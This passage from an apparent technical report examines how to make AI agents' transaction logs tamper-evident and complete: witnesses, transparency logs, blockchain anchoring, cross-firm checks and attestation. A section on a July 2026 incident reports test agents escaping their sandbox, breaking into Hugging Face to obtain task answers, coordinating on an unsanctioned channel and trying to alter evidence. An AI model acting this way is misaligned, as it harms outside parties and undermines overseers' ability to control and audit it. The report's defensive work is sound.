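One dishonest witness could countersign both of Supplier's versions, so Buyer and Carrier may want several witnesses. Suppose there are *n*, and both firms accept a head with *k* countersignatures. Supplier needs *k* signatures on the version for Buyer and *k* on the version for Carrier, making 2*k* in total. An honest witness signs only one version. Let *d* be the number of witnesses that sign both. The number of different witnesses involved is then 2k − d, which cannot exceed *n*:

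2k − d ≤ n, so d ≥ 2k − n

Supplier therefore needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses. With five witnesses, the choice of *k* has these effects:

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for two histories | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

With *k* = 3, witnesses 1, 2 and 3 could sign the version with 400 units, and witnesses 3, 4 and 5 the version with 4,000, so only witness 3 has to cheat by signing both. With *k* = 2, no witness has to cheat, because Supplier can send each version to a separate pair. Requiring all five signatures gives the strongest protection, but an outage at one witness would then stop Supplier from getting its heads countersigned.

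To withstand *f* dishonest witnesses and keep working when *f* witnesses do not respond, the firms need 2k − n > f and k ≤ n − f. Both conditions can hold only if *n* is greater than 3*f*. Four witnesses with three required signatures are therefore enough for *f* = 1. To cheat this arrangement, Supplier would need two dishonest witnesses, compared with one if there were five witnesses and three required signatures.

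The calculation assumes that Buyer and Carrier use the same list of witnesses. If their lists have no witnesses in common, Supplier can show each set of witnesses a different history without any witness cheating.

It also assumes that the witnesses can refuse Supplier. Witnesses that Supplier owns will sign whatever it wants, so they count as dishonest. If Supplier owns three of the five and the rule requires four signatures, it can combine its own three with honest witness 4 for one version and honest witness 5 for the other. Witnesses run by three separate companies may also amount to a single witness if they share a cloud account managed by one contractor, because whoever controls the account controls all three keys.

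### What public certificate logs have shown

The longest-running precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates. Owners of the affected websites had no reliable way to discover them. Google launched the first log in 2013.

A certificate authority now submits each certificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to add it, normally within 24 hours. Chrome and Safari reject certificates without promises from at least two logs, and Firefox adopted a similar rule in 2025. Website owners, or companies they hire, search the logs for certificates the owners did not request.

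Public logs have exposed real misconduct. In 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had never requested. Symantec, a certificate authority, had issued it. Investigations then found that Symantec had issued 187 certificates in total without the domain owners' knowledge. Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates, and in 2018 extended the requirement to every authority whose certificates Chrome accepts. The logs helped only because someone checked them, and they did not stop Symantec from issuing the false certificates.

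Logs have also failed. Some published inconsistent lists of the authorities they accepted. In 2021, one flipped bit corrupted a hash in Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate company DigiCert, and an outside monitor noticed that the signed tree head no longer matched the entries. DigiCert could not correct the hash without contradicting a head it had already signed, so it closed the log to new certificates. A fork in Supplier's log could also be accidental, for example if Supplier restored a backup. Two conflicting signed heads would prove a fault, but a verifier would still have to determine whether Supplier intended it.

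Certificate Transparency offers less evidence about deliberate equivocation. Browsers mostly check the signed promises and do not compare tree heads with one another. A log could give a browser a valid promise and then omit the certificate from the version that monitors see. The rule requiring several logs makes this harder, since more than one log would have to omit the certificate.

Agents also have no equivalent of the browser to enforce logging. Certificate authorities use the logs because most visitors' browsers reject websites with unlogged certificates. Supplier faces no such penalty for an unlogged order unless Buyer refuses to trade without a receipt. Publishing a standard is also not enough to get it adopted. The IETF revised Certificate Transparency in 2021, but the industry did not adopt the new version.

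### SCITT and an evidence custodian for agents

In June 2026 the IETF published RFC 9943, which generalises Certificate Transparency to other signed statements. The architecture, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), has three main roles. An issuer signs a statement, for instance about a piece of software. A transparency service logs the statement and returns a receipt. A relying party can later check the statement and receipt, even if the service is offline.

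The service checks the issuer's signature and applies its own registration policy before it logs a statement. The policy must also be in the log, so that an auditor can repeat the checks as they stood at the time. An issuer can register a hash instead of a confidential document, and can register the same statement with several services.

The architecture requires the service to keep one append-only sequence and show it consistently to everyone. It doesn't specify the method, which could be trusted hardware, agreement among several computers or cryptographic evidence. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. A receipt therefore shows Buyer that its order is in one version of the service's log, but not that Carrier sees the same version. To check that, the firms would still need to use witnesses or compare log heads.

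Even an honest service would accept a record for 400 units and another for 4,000 if Supplier signed both, but Buyer and Carrier can find both in the same log. The IETF also warns that the order of registration may differ from the order of signing, and that an issuer may choose not to register a statement.

RFC 9943 does not define the exact requests that software sends to a service. *SCRAPI* (Birkholz, 2026), which was still a draft in May 2026, proposes a web interface for them.

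The architecture's examples concern software, but *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts it to agents. The profile is an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 15 October 2026 unless Emirdag renews it. The agent's operator signs one record for each "material action", such as a payment, a contract or a change to an outside system that is hard to undo. An evidence custodian acts as the transparency service. The custodian must be independent of the operator and have no financial or operational interest in what the agent does.

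When Supplier's agent accepts the order, Supplier sends the custodian a signed record with a sequence number and the hash of the previous record. The custodian checks the signature and the hash, and confirms that the sequence number is the next one. It also rejects a record that Supplier's software captured more than 300 seconds earlier, which limits how long Supplier can wait before committing to an account of events. However, Supplier reports the capture time itself, so this rule does not catch a false time. If the record passes the checks, the custodian issues a receipt with the record's position and the time of admission.

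Emirdag says the guarantees are void if one organisation is both operator and custodian. A custodian that colludes with the operator can also forge or suppress evidence, and firms that rely only on its receipts will not notice. The draft nevertheless claims that SCITT guarantees every relying party the same version of the evidence. With a single custodian, this holds only if the custodian is honest, which Emirdag lists separately as a trust assumption. Outside witnesses would let firms check this assumption.

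The draft does not yet fully apply SCITT. It uses a plain hash chain and leaves alignment with the standard receipt format, which RFC 9943 requires, to a later revision. It also gives each agent identifier a separate chain, so Supplier could record 400 units under one identifier and 4,000 under another without breaking either chain.

### Anchoring and the unprotected interval

A supplier can also anchor its log by regularly sending the newest head to an outside party, such as a timestamp service. The service returns a signed token containing the head and the current time.

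A timestamp does not prevent equivocation, because the service will sign any hash it receives. Supplier can get one token for the history with 400 units and another for the history with 4,000. To prevent this, Buyer and Carrier need a shared place to look up the log, where a second head for the same position would be visible.

Records written since the last anchor have no protection. At 30 actions a minute and one anchor every ten minutes, Supplier can rewrite up to 30 × 10 = 300 records without contradicting an anchor. If the outside service takes two minutes to accept each head, the maximum rises to 360. Anchoring once a minute reduces the maximum to 30, plus any records written before the service accepts the head.

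The anchoring interval matters more for some attacks than others. Buyer complains two days after the order, and by then even an hourly anchor would have fixed the original records. But an intruder who breaks in just before the next anchor can remove ten minutes of evidence about how the attack began. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* recommends immediate anchoring for important events, such as human approvals, and periodic batches for routine messages. Supplier could anchor its log before the truck leaves, whatever the schedule. Its signed receipt to Buyer already fixes the record of the order, provided that Buyer keeps the receipt.

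Anchors may not follow the order of events. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* notes that network delays and fees can change the order in which a blockchain accepts entries. The firms therefore still need sequence numbers and links between records.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built and measured a system that anchors agents' logs on a blockchain. Each record covers the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what ran and what changed. It also identifies the documents and code that the agent used and who delegated the task. The software links the records in a hash chain and groups them into epochs, usually of 100. It then builds a Merkle tree for each epoch and links the root *M* to the previous epoch:

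R_t = H(M_t || R_{t−1})

For each epoch, the operator anchors only the 32-byte value R_t and a hash of the previous value on the blockchain. A missing epoch breaks the link to the next. If the operator anchors two values for the same epoch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour.

Writing a record took a median of 47.6 microseconds with the full system and 20.3 microseconds with plain text logging. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per record. About one record in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because the software had to prepare and sign a blockchain transaction at the end of the epoch. These times exclude network delays. In normal use, the agent would keep working while the blockchain processed the anchor.

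To estimate the cost of anchoring, Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 transactions to a test network and measured the computing work each required. They applied assumed fees for Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and for a "layer 2", a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. The table gives the cost of anchoring 100,000 records when the agent writes one record a second.

| Records per anchor | Unprotected interval | Cost on a layer 2 | Cost on Ethereum |
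|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The cost depends on the number of anchors, not the number of records. At the same rates, one anchor every ten minutes would cost Supplier about 33 cents a day on a layer 2 and about $990 a day on Ethereum. Fees change constantly, so these figures are only illustrative.

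Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at every position except the final record, and the Merkle trees detected those too. Neither detected any of the ten forks, but with anchoring the verifier detected them all. This follows almost directly from the design, because a changed history has a different hash from the one on the blockchain. It also depends on the verifier looking up the right anchor.

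The prototype's Merkle trees have the duplicated-hash flaw described earlier, which affects epochs of 100 records. A record and its extra copy would carry the same sequence number, so a verifier who checks sequence numbers should notice the duplicate, but one who checks only the root would not.

Halo-record's witness requires no blockchain fees, and its stored count shows how many records should exist, but Buyer and Carrier must trust that witness. With Agent Flight Recorder, they can read the anchor themselves and check one order without obtaining the whole log.

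### Whether the firms need a blockchain

The case for a blockchain is strongest when Buyer's agent finds a new supplier abroad and tries to order within seconds. The two firms have no shared auditor and no time to agree on witnesses. If both already accept the same public blockchain, they can use it because both can read it and neither controls it. The anchor also survives if Supplier goes bankrupt. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain justified when firms have not agreed on a neutral intermediary in advance, but accept that a transparency log or timestamp service may be cheaper and simpler for firms with an established relationship.

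Buyer and Carrier have to know which blockchain, program and account Supplier uses, so it goes too far to say that a blockchain needs no prior agreement about where to commit the log. Agent Flight Recorder's operators publish these details separately, for example in a signed file. If Supplier gives Buyer one account and Carrier another, it can anchor a different history under each, and both will pass verification. The firms therefore need a common directory of accounts, much like the common list of witnesses.

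The experiment did not include a timestamp service or a transparency log, so it does not show whether a blockchain works better than either. The conclusion that only a blockchain allows neutral verification is based on a comparison of trust assumptions. That comparison treats each alternative as a single service that everyone must trust, and leaves out a log with several independent witnesses, where 2k − n witnesses would have to cheat to support conflicting histories.

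Using a blockchain also means that Supplier has to manage a funded account and its key, and fees can rise suddenly. Many layer 2 networks rely on one computer to order transactions. That computer can delay an anchor, although users can often bypass it by sending the transaction through Ethereum. Supplier could also delay its own anchors and blame an outage, so somebody has to watch for gaps. Personal data that reaches a permanent ledger also raises legal problems.

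A private blockchain, which only approved members maintain, avoids the fees of a public one. But if Supplier and its subsidiaries control enough of the members, they can rewrite it, so the firms have to consider whether the members are independent, as they do with witnesses.

Buyer, Supplier and Carrier already have contracts, so they can name four independent witnesses and require signatures from three of them. This protects them against forks without a blockchain account. For agents that meet only once, a public blockchain with a reliable directory of accounts is more attractive. In either case the outside parties hold only hashes, so Buyer still has to keep its own copy of the order.

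## Finding missing records and rebuilding a case from several firms' logs

Buyer's copy of the order does little to settle a dispute about a later message. Suppose Buyer ordered 4,000 units by mistake, then sent a correction changing the quantity to 400. Supplier's agent received the correction an hour before the truck left but never logged it. All the hashes in Supplier's log match, and independent witnesses have countersigned its heads. These checks cover only records in the log, so they cannot detect the omission.

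### Why a valid log can be incomplete

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that such checks can never show that a log is complete. Applied to the order, the argument starts with a claim by Supplier that its agent acted on every correction it received. Two histories are possible:

- History 1: Buyer never sent a correction.
- History 2: Buyer sent one, and Supplier's agent ignored it and logged nothing.

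Supplier's log is the same in both. Let *V* be any rule that reaches a verdict from that log alone. Then

log(history 1) = log(history 2), so V(log(history 1)) = V(log(history 2))

Supplier's claim is true in history 1 and false in history 2, so "supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong in one of them, and a reliable rule has to return "undecidable". Signatures and countersigned heads don't change this, because the missing event affects neither. The verifier needs a second record that would differ between the two histories, written by someone Supplier does not control.

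Refuting a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. In the paper's invented example, a firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. The auditor has logs from the agent, the server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway. If the approval log is complete, one delivered email without an approval contradicts the claim. To support the claim, the auditor has to match every delivery at the gateway with an approval.

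For another email, the verdict is "undecidable" because the firm has lost an hour of the approval log, and the missing hour may have contained the approval. The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four. Either the agent or an employee who uses the same account may have sent the fourth.

The paper reports no tests of this method on real logs. Its proof assumes that the audited firm may leave out events but never invents them, and that the second writer is accurate. Those assumptions suit an agent and a mail gateway better than they suit Buyer and Supplier, because both have money at stake and either could invent a message.

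Current software rarely provides a second writer. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 frameworks for running agents, and in all of them the harness, the software that drives the agent, was the only writer of the record. In a test with five harnesses and 14 tasks, AI models and a human panel used the records to answer questions about the runs. Readers identified what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but the best reader noticed only half of the changes the researchers had made to the records.

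The researchers also kept a separate log of what passed between the harness and the model. An entry found only in the separate log points to an omission from the harness's own log, and an entry found only in the harness's log points to a fabrication. According to *Auditable Claims*, a hash chain over the harness's log flagged none of 28 such omissions and fabrications, while comparison with the separate log flagged all 28.

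An agent's own summary of its work cannot replace either record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,115 sessions and found that they mentioned 9.4% of the actions on average. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical summary made four claims.

### Comparing two firms' logs of one hop

Buyer and Supplier each log the hop between them, so a verifier can check one log against the other. The verifier first has to pair up the entries, and retries can make this difficult. If Buyer's agent gets no answer and sends the order again, Buyer may log two messages where Supplier logs one order. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (2026) recommends an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across retries so that the recipient applies the request only once. The key also lets the verifier recognise the second message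 as a retry rather than a second order that Supplier failed to log.

The table shows four possible results for Buyer's correction.

| Buyer's log | Supplier's log | What the verifier may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Sent: "400, please" | Received: "400, please" | Both firms accept that this message passed between them |
| Sent: "400, please" | Received: "4,000, please" | A message probably passed, but at least one record does not match what the other firm sent or received |
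| Sent: "400, please" | No record | The message never arrived, Supplier failed to keep a record of it, or Buyer invented it |
| No record | No record | Nothing, because the logs would look the same if Buyer had never sent a correction |

Matching records are most convincing when the firms have opposing interests. Supplier's record of the correction hurts Supplier, so it is believable even without a matching record from Buyer. Matching records of something that benefits both firms, such as a delivery date that qualifies them for an insurance payment, are much weaker evidence. A match also doesn't show that Supplier acted on the correction.

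If the records conflict, the verifier can check which existed before the dispute. Suppose Carrier holds an earlier head that covers Buyer's record, but nobody outside Supplier holds one that covers Supplier's. Supplier could then have rewritten its record after the complaint, but Buyer could not have. If outsiders hold early heads for both, the records already differed before the complaint, and an error in converting or transmitting the message becomes more likely. If Buyer signs its messages, Supplier should also be able to produce a signed message that says 4,000.

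If only Buyer has a record of the correction, a signed receipt from Supplier would prove that Supplier's log is incomplete, but Supplier may have withheld the receipt. If only Supplier has a record and it bears Buyer's signature, Supplier probably did not invent it. The verifier should then check whether an agent bypassed Buyer's log or someone stole Buyer's key.

A missing record is not by itself evidence of dishonesty. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on cyberattack investigations, lists innocent causes including filters that discard or merge too many entries, devices whose logs nobody collected, and failures in the collecting software. Attackers also remove evidence, which may leave a gap that looks the same.

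If neither log has a record of the event, the verifier needs evidence from elsewhere. Carrier may have received a copy of the correction, or Buyer's telephone bill may show a call to the warehouse. If the two firms agreed to hide the event, cross-links help only if one of the firms had already given a third party a head that covers the event.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that incomplete records can still reliably narrow down what an agent did. For instance, a surviving delegation token for 400 units shows that the agent was allowed to order up to 400. It rules out a larger order only if some software refused orders above that limit.

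### Recording an action before it happens

One way to prevent omissions is to make the record a condition of the action. In the system that *Bounded Agents* describes, every tool call has to pass through a gateway outside the agent's control. When Supplier's agent tries to book a truck:

1. the gateway passes the request to a component that checks it against the agent's permissions and earlier actions;
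2. that component confirms that it can reach the evidence store, and refuses the booking if it cannot;
3. the gateway writes the record, which includes the action, its details and the decision, to the store;
4. the gateway sends the booking to Carrier.

The agent can reach Carrier only through the gateway, so a compromised agent cannot book first and log later, as it could with Sharif's format. All 99 of the paper's test scenarios had the expected outcome, including those in which the evidence store was unavailable or failed during a session. The checks took a median of about 0.05 milliseconds, excluding the time to write to a remote store.

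*Bounded Agents* calls the resulting record complete, meaning that every executed action has evidence. This holds only for actions that pass through the gateway. If Supplier's agent also has a password for Carrier's website, it can book a truck there without leaving a record. The guarantee also assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway or the store. Buyer has little reason to believe this if Supplier runs both.

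The log can also record an action that never happened. If the gateway crashes between steps 3 and 4, the log will contain a booking that Carrier never received. A second record of the result, or Carrier's receipt, would show whether the booking went through. Refusing to act without a record also means that an outage of the evidence store stops all of Supplier's orders.

The method is weaker for incoming messages. Supplier's gateway can stop its agent from booking a truck without a record, but it cannot stop Buyer from sending a correction. Supplier could require its software to log every message before the agent sees it, but Buyer would still have to trust Supplier to do so.

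### Numbered messages and visible gaps

If Buyer numbers its messages to Supplier, an omission is easier to see. Suppose message 1 is the order, message 2 a question about packaging, message 3 the correction and message 4 the delivery address. If Supplier logs only messages 1, 2 and 4, the gap shows that message 3 is missing. Supplier's software should have detected the gap when message 4 arrived and requested message 3 again, even if Supplier says that message got lost.

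*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) builds an architecture on this idea. Separate recorders log calls to the language model, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to an agent's memory, and delegations. They keep their signing keys in protected hardware, and the agents cannot give them instructions. (The paper calls them witnesses, but they record events inside a system, unlike the outside parties that countersign heads.) Each recorder numbers the entries on each channel, links them in a hash chain and continuously publishes Merkle roots to a transparency log. If entry 42 arrives straight after entry 40, the software can raise an alarm immediately.

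A missing event leaves a gap in the numbering only if it was assigned a number. If Supplier controls a recorder and keeps Buyer's correction from reaching it, the next message gets the next number and no gap appears. If Buyer numbers its own messages before signing them, Supplier cannot renumber them to hide the gap. But if the correction is the last message, no later number reveals that it is missing. Buyer could then send a signed final count of its messages, but Supplier might ignore that too.

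Sardianos and colleagues accept that a dishonest recorder cannot be defeated within one organisation. Their architecture can only turn its dishonesty into an inconsistency with another organisation's records. They therefore grade the evidence:

| Grade | Evidence | What it may support |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account pieced together from apparent connections | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record with no gaps on its channels, from one recorder | A description of what the recorder captured |
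| E2 | The same, plus replays in which the harm does or does not occur when an event is removed | A claim about the cause |
| E3 | The same, confirmed by independent recorders in separate organisations | A claim that a particular person or firm was responsible |

By this standard, Supplier's log alone could never establish that Buyer was at fault. E2 may be impossible to achieve anyway if a firm uses a commercial language model that changes without notice, because the replays would then run on a different model.

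HANSARD also requires a signed "readiness profile" before the system starts work. The profile lists the channels that the recorders cover and the known channels that they don't. If Supplier's profile lists email as uncovered, the absence of an emailed correction from the log is no evidence that none arrived. It is better evidence if the profile lists email as covered. Nobody can list a channel they don't know about, so if an agent finds a new way to communicate, the log will show no gap where those messages are missing.

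Sardianos and colleagues present HANSARD as an architecture and have not built or tested a complete system. They do not know whether a busy system could handle the overhead of recording at all five points.

### A list of what a case must contain

Numbering can show that message 3 is missing, but not that a required step never took place. The verifier can detect a missing step by checking the case against a list of required evidence, such as an order, an acceptance, a freight booking and a delivery note for each purchase.

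The list should follow from the question in dispute. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) considers a basic log that shows only what happened, when, and whether the software permitted it. Such a log cannot establish whether an agent's authority was valid when the agent used it. The verifier also needs to know whether someone had granted the authority, whether it covered this action, and whether it had expired or been revoked. Similarly, proving that a manager could have stopped the order requires evidence that the manager had the power and enough time to do so.

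*A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) turns such a list into an automatic check for work that agents exchange over the A2A protocol. Its example is a medical insurance claim. A doctor opens a case, the doctor's agent orders a test, a laboratory's agent returns the result, and an insurer's agent receives the claim. The verifier works offline from a bundle of saved evidence, because the firms' systems may no longer be available when a dispute begins.

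Each step is an event, and each link states that one event is required evidence for another:

doctor opens case → test order → laboratory result → insurance claim

The software hashes the events and the links. Leaving out some fixed labels, the calculation is:

- e_v = H(canon(event v))
- l_uv = H(canon(type of link, e_u, e_v))
- case root = Merkle root of all the event hashes followed by all the link hashes

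The event hash covers the case number, the event's position in the workflow and a hash of its content. The link hash covers the hashes of the two events it connects, so attaching the laboratory result to a different order would change the link hash. Another hash covers the A2A messages behind each agent's event. The verifier also needs the expected case root, recorded when someone saved the bundle, and a profile, which is the set of rules for a valid case.

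The verifier runs two kinds of check. The first recomputes all the hashes and compares the case root with the expected one, which detects changes made after the root was fixed. The second applies the profile. In the medical example:

- all four events must be present and belong to the same case;
- the three required links must connect them;
- each event must have a later position than the one it depends on;
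- every event in the bundle must lead, directly or indirectly, to the final claim;
- a receipt must be present if the firms have chosen to require one.

The result is either "supported" or "rejected", with a code for each problem. The codes distinguish altered evidence from intact but insufficient evidence. In a dispute, a changed laboratory result suggests misconduct or damage, whereas a missing one may mean that nobody did the test.

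Alshammari and Bahsi tested one valid bundle and 13 faulty versions of it.

| Type of fault | Bundles | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence altered after hashing | 6 | An event's case number, content hash or position; a link; an A2A message; or the removal of the laboratory result after fixing the root |
| Evidence intact but insufficient | 7 | A missing doctor's instruction, test order, laboratory result or receipt; an event from another case; events in the wrong order; or a link to an event that was not there |

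The verifier accepted the valid bundle and rejected the other 13, and its findings included the expected code for each rejection. In a separate test, it accepted a valid bundle made with the official A2A software kit.

These results show that the program works as designed, but they give little evidence of how it would perform in a real dispute. Alshammari and Bahsi used synthetic data and a single healthcare profile, and they chose the faults themselves. In three runs on a laptop, the profile checks for a chain of 100 events took a median of 0.263 milliseconds, excluding the hash checks. A second program, which does check other kinds of evidence, took about 1.1 milliseconds, but it is not the verifier described here. The complete check is probably still fast, since a case contains few events and hashing each one takes little time.

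The case root also has the duplicated-hash flaw described earlier, so adding a second copy of the valid case's last link would not change the root. The flaw looks minor here because an extra copy of a genuine link adds no false support, but a later version should fix it.

A more serious problem for Buyer is that a profile can require only steps that every case should have, and most orders have no correction. Including the correction could even cause a rejection under the rule that every event must lead to the final claim. If Supplier's agent ignored the correction, no link would lead from it to the shipment, and the verifier would report it as orphaned evidence. Supplier would therefore get a better result by leaving the correction out before fixing the root.

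The firms could close this gap by combining the list with numbered messages. Their profile could require both firms to sign a final statement of how many messages each sent in the case. If the statement says Buyer sent four and the bundle contains only three of them, the verifier would reject the bundle. This works only if Buyer refuses to sign a wrong count, so two firms that agree on a false count would still pass.

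### Who fixes the root and the profile

A2A-CaseVerify assumes that the case root is trustworthy. Alshammari and Bahsi warn that if an attacker controls the root, the verifier's decision is meaningless. For example, in one of their tests they removed the laboratory result before computing the root, so all the hashes matched and only the profile revealed that the result was missing.

If Supplier assembles the evidence after the complaint, it can also leave out the correction and compute a valid root. The firms therefore have to commit to the evidence as the work proceeds. Buyer and Supplier could, for example, co-sign a root after each important step and send it to an outside witness. If they disagree about whether the correction belongs in the case, each can register its own root. The verifier could then compare the two bundles, and the registered roots would be evidence that both existed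 before the truck left.

Firms can disagree just as much about the profile. Suppose Buyer's rules require a second confirmation for any order above 500 units, and Supplier's do not. Intact evidence for an order of 4,000 units without a second confirmation would fail under Buyer's profile and pass under Supplier's. In the prototype, the profile is part of the program. It has no version number and the case root does not cover it, so the verifier cannot determine which rules applied at the time of the order.

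*Auditable Claims* requires the parties to set the policy and its version, the period and actions covered, the records and their writers, and the decision rule before any verdict. Buyer and Supplier could put these terms in their supply contract and include a hash of them in every case root. If they never agreed on a profile, a neutral verifier can run each firm's profile and report where the results differ. It cannot decide which firm's rules should have applied, because that depends on the contract and the law.

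### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows how investigators rebuild events when none of these arrangements exist. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents escaped their isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the tasks, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. Neither company knew at the time that the agents had crossed from OpenAI's systems into Hugging Face's.

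The evidence was split among several organisations.

| Organisation | Evidence it held | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Records of the agents' reasoning, actions and outputs; data from an internal software store that the agents had misused; security alerts | Many agents shared one login for the store |
| Hugging Face | More than 17,000 recorded actions; stolen credentials; traces of outside accounts and servers | Its findings depend on the machines and logs that it examined |
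| A storage service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | Files that the agents had left in a user's account | The files covered only what the agents chose to store there |
| Other online services | Traces of traffic that the agents relayed through them | Some connections were short-lived |

OpenAI had warning signs well before the intrusion. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside its research network. Staff traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were using the software store to exchange messages, but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the store. Staff then took the store offline and preserved its data. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the messages mattered.

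Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. At that point, neither company knew that they each held part of the evidence.

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July, after another alert at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff preserved files from the storage account and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response. It also said its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's software store and the same storage account. The two sets of records had no shared case number or cross-link, so the companies matched them through the credentials, address and account that the agents happened to leave in both.

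This is the case where both firms have matching records, and the match is strong because it embarrassed OpenAI. But the records were not matched until a week after the intrusion ended, and the match depended on both companies disclosing their findings. It might have taken longer if the agents had not stored the credentials in an account that OpenAI could find.

The volume of evidence was another obstacle. The Record reported that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with AI models, but usage restrictions blocked the work, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. OpenAI searched millions of records of past training and test runs for similar behaviour.

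METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the AI safety group Redwood Research carried out an independent investigation. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* summarises their findings that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents also tried to alter evidence of their conduct. METR and Redwood reported that these attempts had limited success, and OpenAI found no effect on the logs that its monitors used.

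Agents can communicate through a channel that nobody thought to monitor, as they did with the message board. OpenAI had provided a separate tool for agents to work together, and a recorder attached to that tool would have missed the board. HANSARD's recorder for tool calls might have captured the agents' requests to the software store, but as downloads and uploads, not as messages. Investigators could still count the messages because the store had kept them. If the agents had used a channel that saved nothing, the messages might have been lost.

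OpenAI lists 41 Hugging Face servers on which its agents ran code in the intrusion, and describes one event as the first known instance of an agent running its own commands there. There could have been an earlier instance for which no record survives.

Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its databases on the machines it examined. The blogger Dubach points out that data could have left the company without appearing in the logs under review. Hugging Face also said that it had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. When SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* appeared, only Hugging Face's own investigation supported that statement. To support it fully, an outsider would need a list of every change to those files during the intrusion, from a source that the agents could not have reached.

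## Whether a valid record describes what the agent did

A record can pass every check and still be false. Suppose Supplier's warehouse agent counts packs of ten instead of units, and logs "400 loaded" while 4,000 units go onto the truck. Once the software has hashed and signed that entry, the audit chain preserves the wrong figure just as it would the right one. Supplier can add a correction later, but the original entry keeps its valid signature.

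### Four claims behind one entry

An entry such as "model booked a truck after the warehouse confirmed 400 units" makes several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | In the example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent this message | Supplier's agent sent Carrier a booking | Supplier's signature, and Carrier's receipt to show that the booking arrived |
| The tool returned this result | The warehouse system answered "400 loaded" | The warehouse system's signature on its answer and on a hash of the request |
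| The model produced this output | Supplier's language model wrote the booking | Attestation, a replay of the model or a mathematical proof |
| This happened in the world | 400 units went onto the truck | A count, weight or photograph from someone with no stake in the answer |

In this case, Supplier sent the booking, the warehouse system returned "400 loaded" and the model wrote the text. Only the claim about the truck is false, and better evidence for the other claims would not reveal that.

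How strongly a record supports what a tool answered depends on where the recording software sits. Khare, who develops a recorder for agents, explains that a hook receives only the events its host program sends, and a wrapper receives only the calls to one function. If a hook logs "400 loaded", the entry is the host program's account of what the tool answered. A signature from the warehouse system is stronger evidence because the agent's software cannot produce it. A counterparty's receipt is stronger than the operator's own log for the same reason.

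Salfeld-Nebgen argues that watching the agent is not enough to establish facts about the world. Monitoring software captures the tool's name and the values passed to it, and a well-formed booking for 400 units looks the same whatever is on the truck. His hub therefore requests signed statements from outside sources. How those sources got their information matters more than how many there are. A warehouse count and an invoice that both come from Supplier's stock database amount to one source, whereas a reading from Carrier's scale could reveal a mistake in that database.

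### How attestation works

Buyer may not be able to trust Supplier's account of which software produced a record, because Supplier may have replaced the software or may not want to admit which version ran. With attestation, Buyer relies instead on a report signed by hardware. Attestation often uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that prevents the machine's administrators from accessing a program's memory. The IETF's *RFC 9334* (2023) describes an architecture in which a trusted starting component measures the other components and signs the measurements, and another party then appraises them.

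Applied to Supplier's sales agent, the steps could be:

1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When Supplier starts the agent, the chip hashes the software that it loads. This hash is the measurement.
3. The agent's software generates its own signing key inside the TEE.
4. Buyer sends a new random number.
5. The chip signs a report:

   report = Sign(chip key, measurement || random number || H(agent's public key))

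6. Buyer, or an appraisal service that Buyer trusts, checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurement with an approved value.

The random number stops Supplier from presenting an old report. The hash of the agent's public key links the report to later records. Without it, Supplier could attest one machine and do business from another.

A match shows that the approved software started, so its value to Buyer depends on who approved that software. If Supplier provided the approved value, Buyer learns only that Supplier ran the software it says it ran. Buyer learns much more if an auditor has read the source code and can rebuild the program with the same hash. Even then, the audit may have missed a bug that confuses packs with units, and software with that bug will pass attestation every time. The configuration check in Agent Trust Infrastructure has the same limit. Closed-source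 tools are even harder to check, because an outsider may be able to hash only the tool's name, version and interface.

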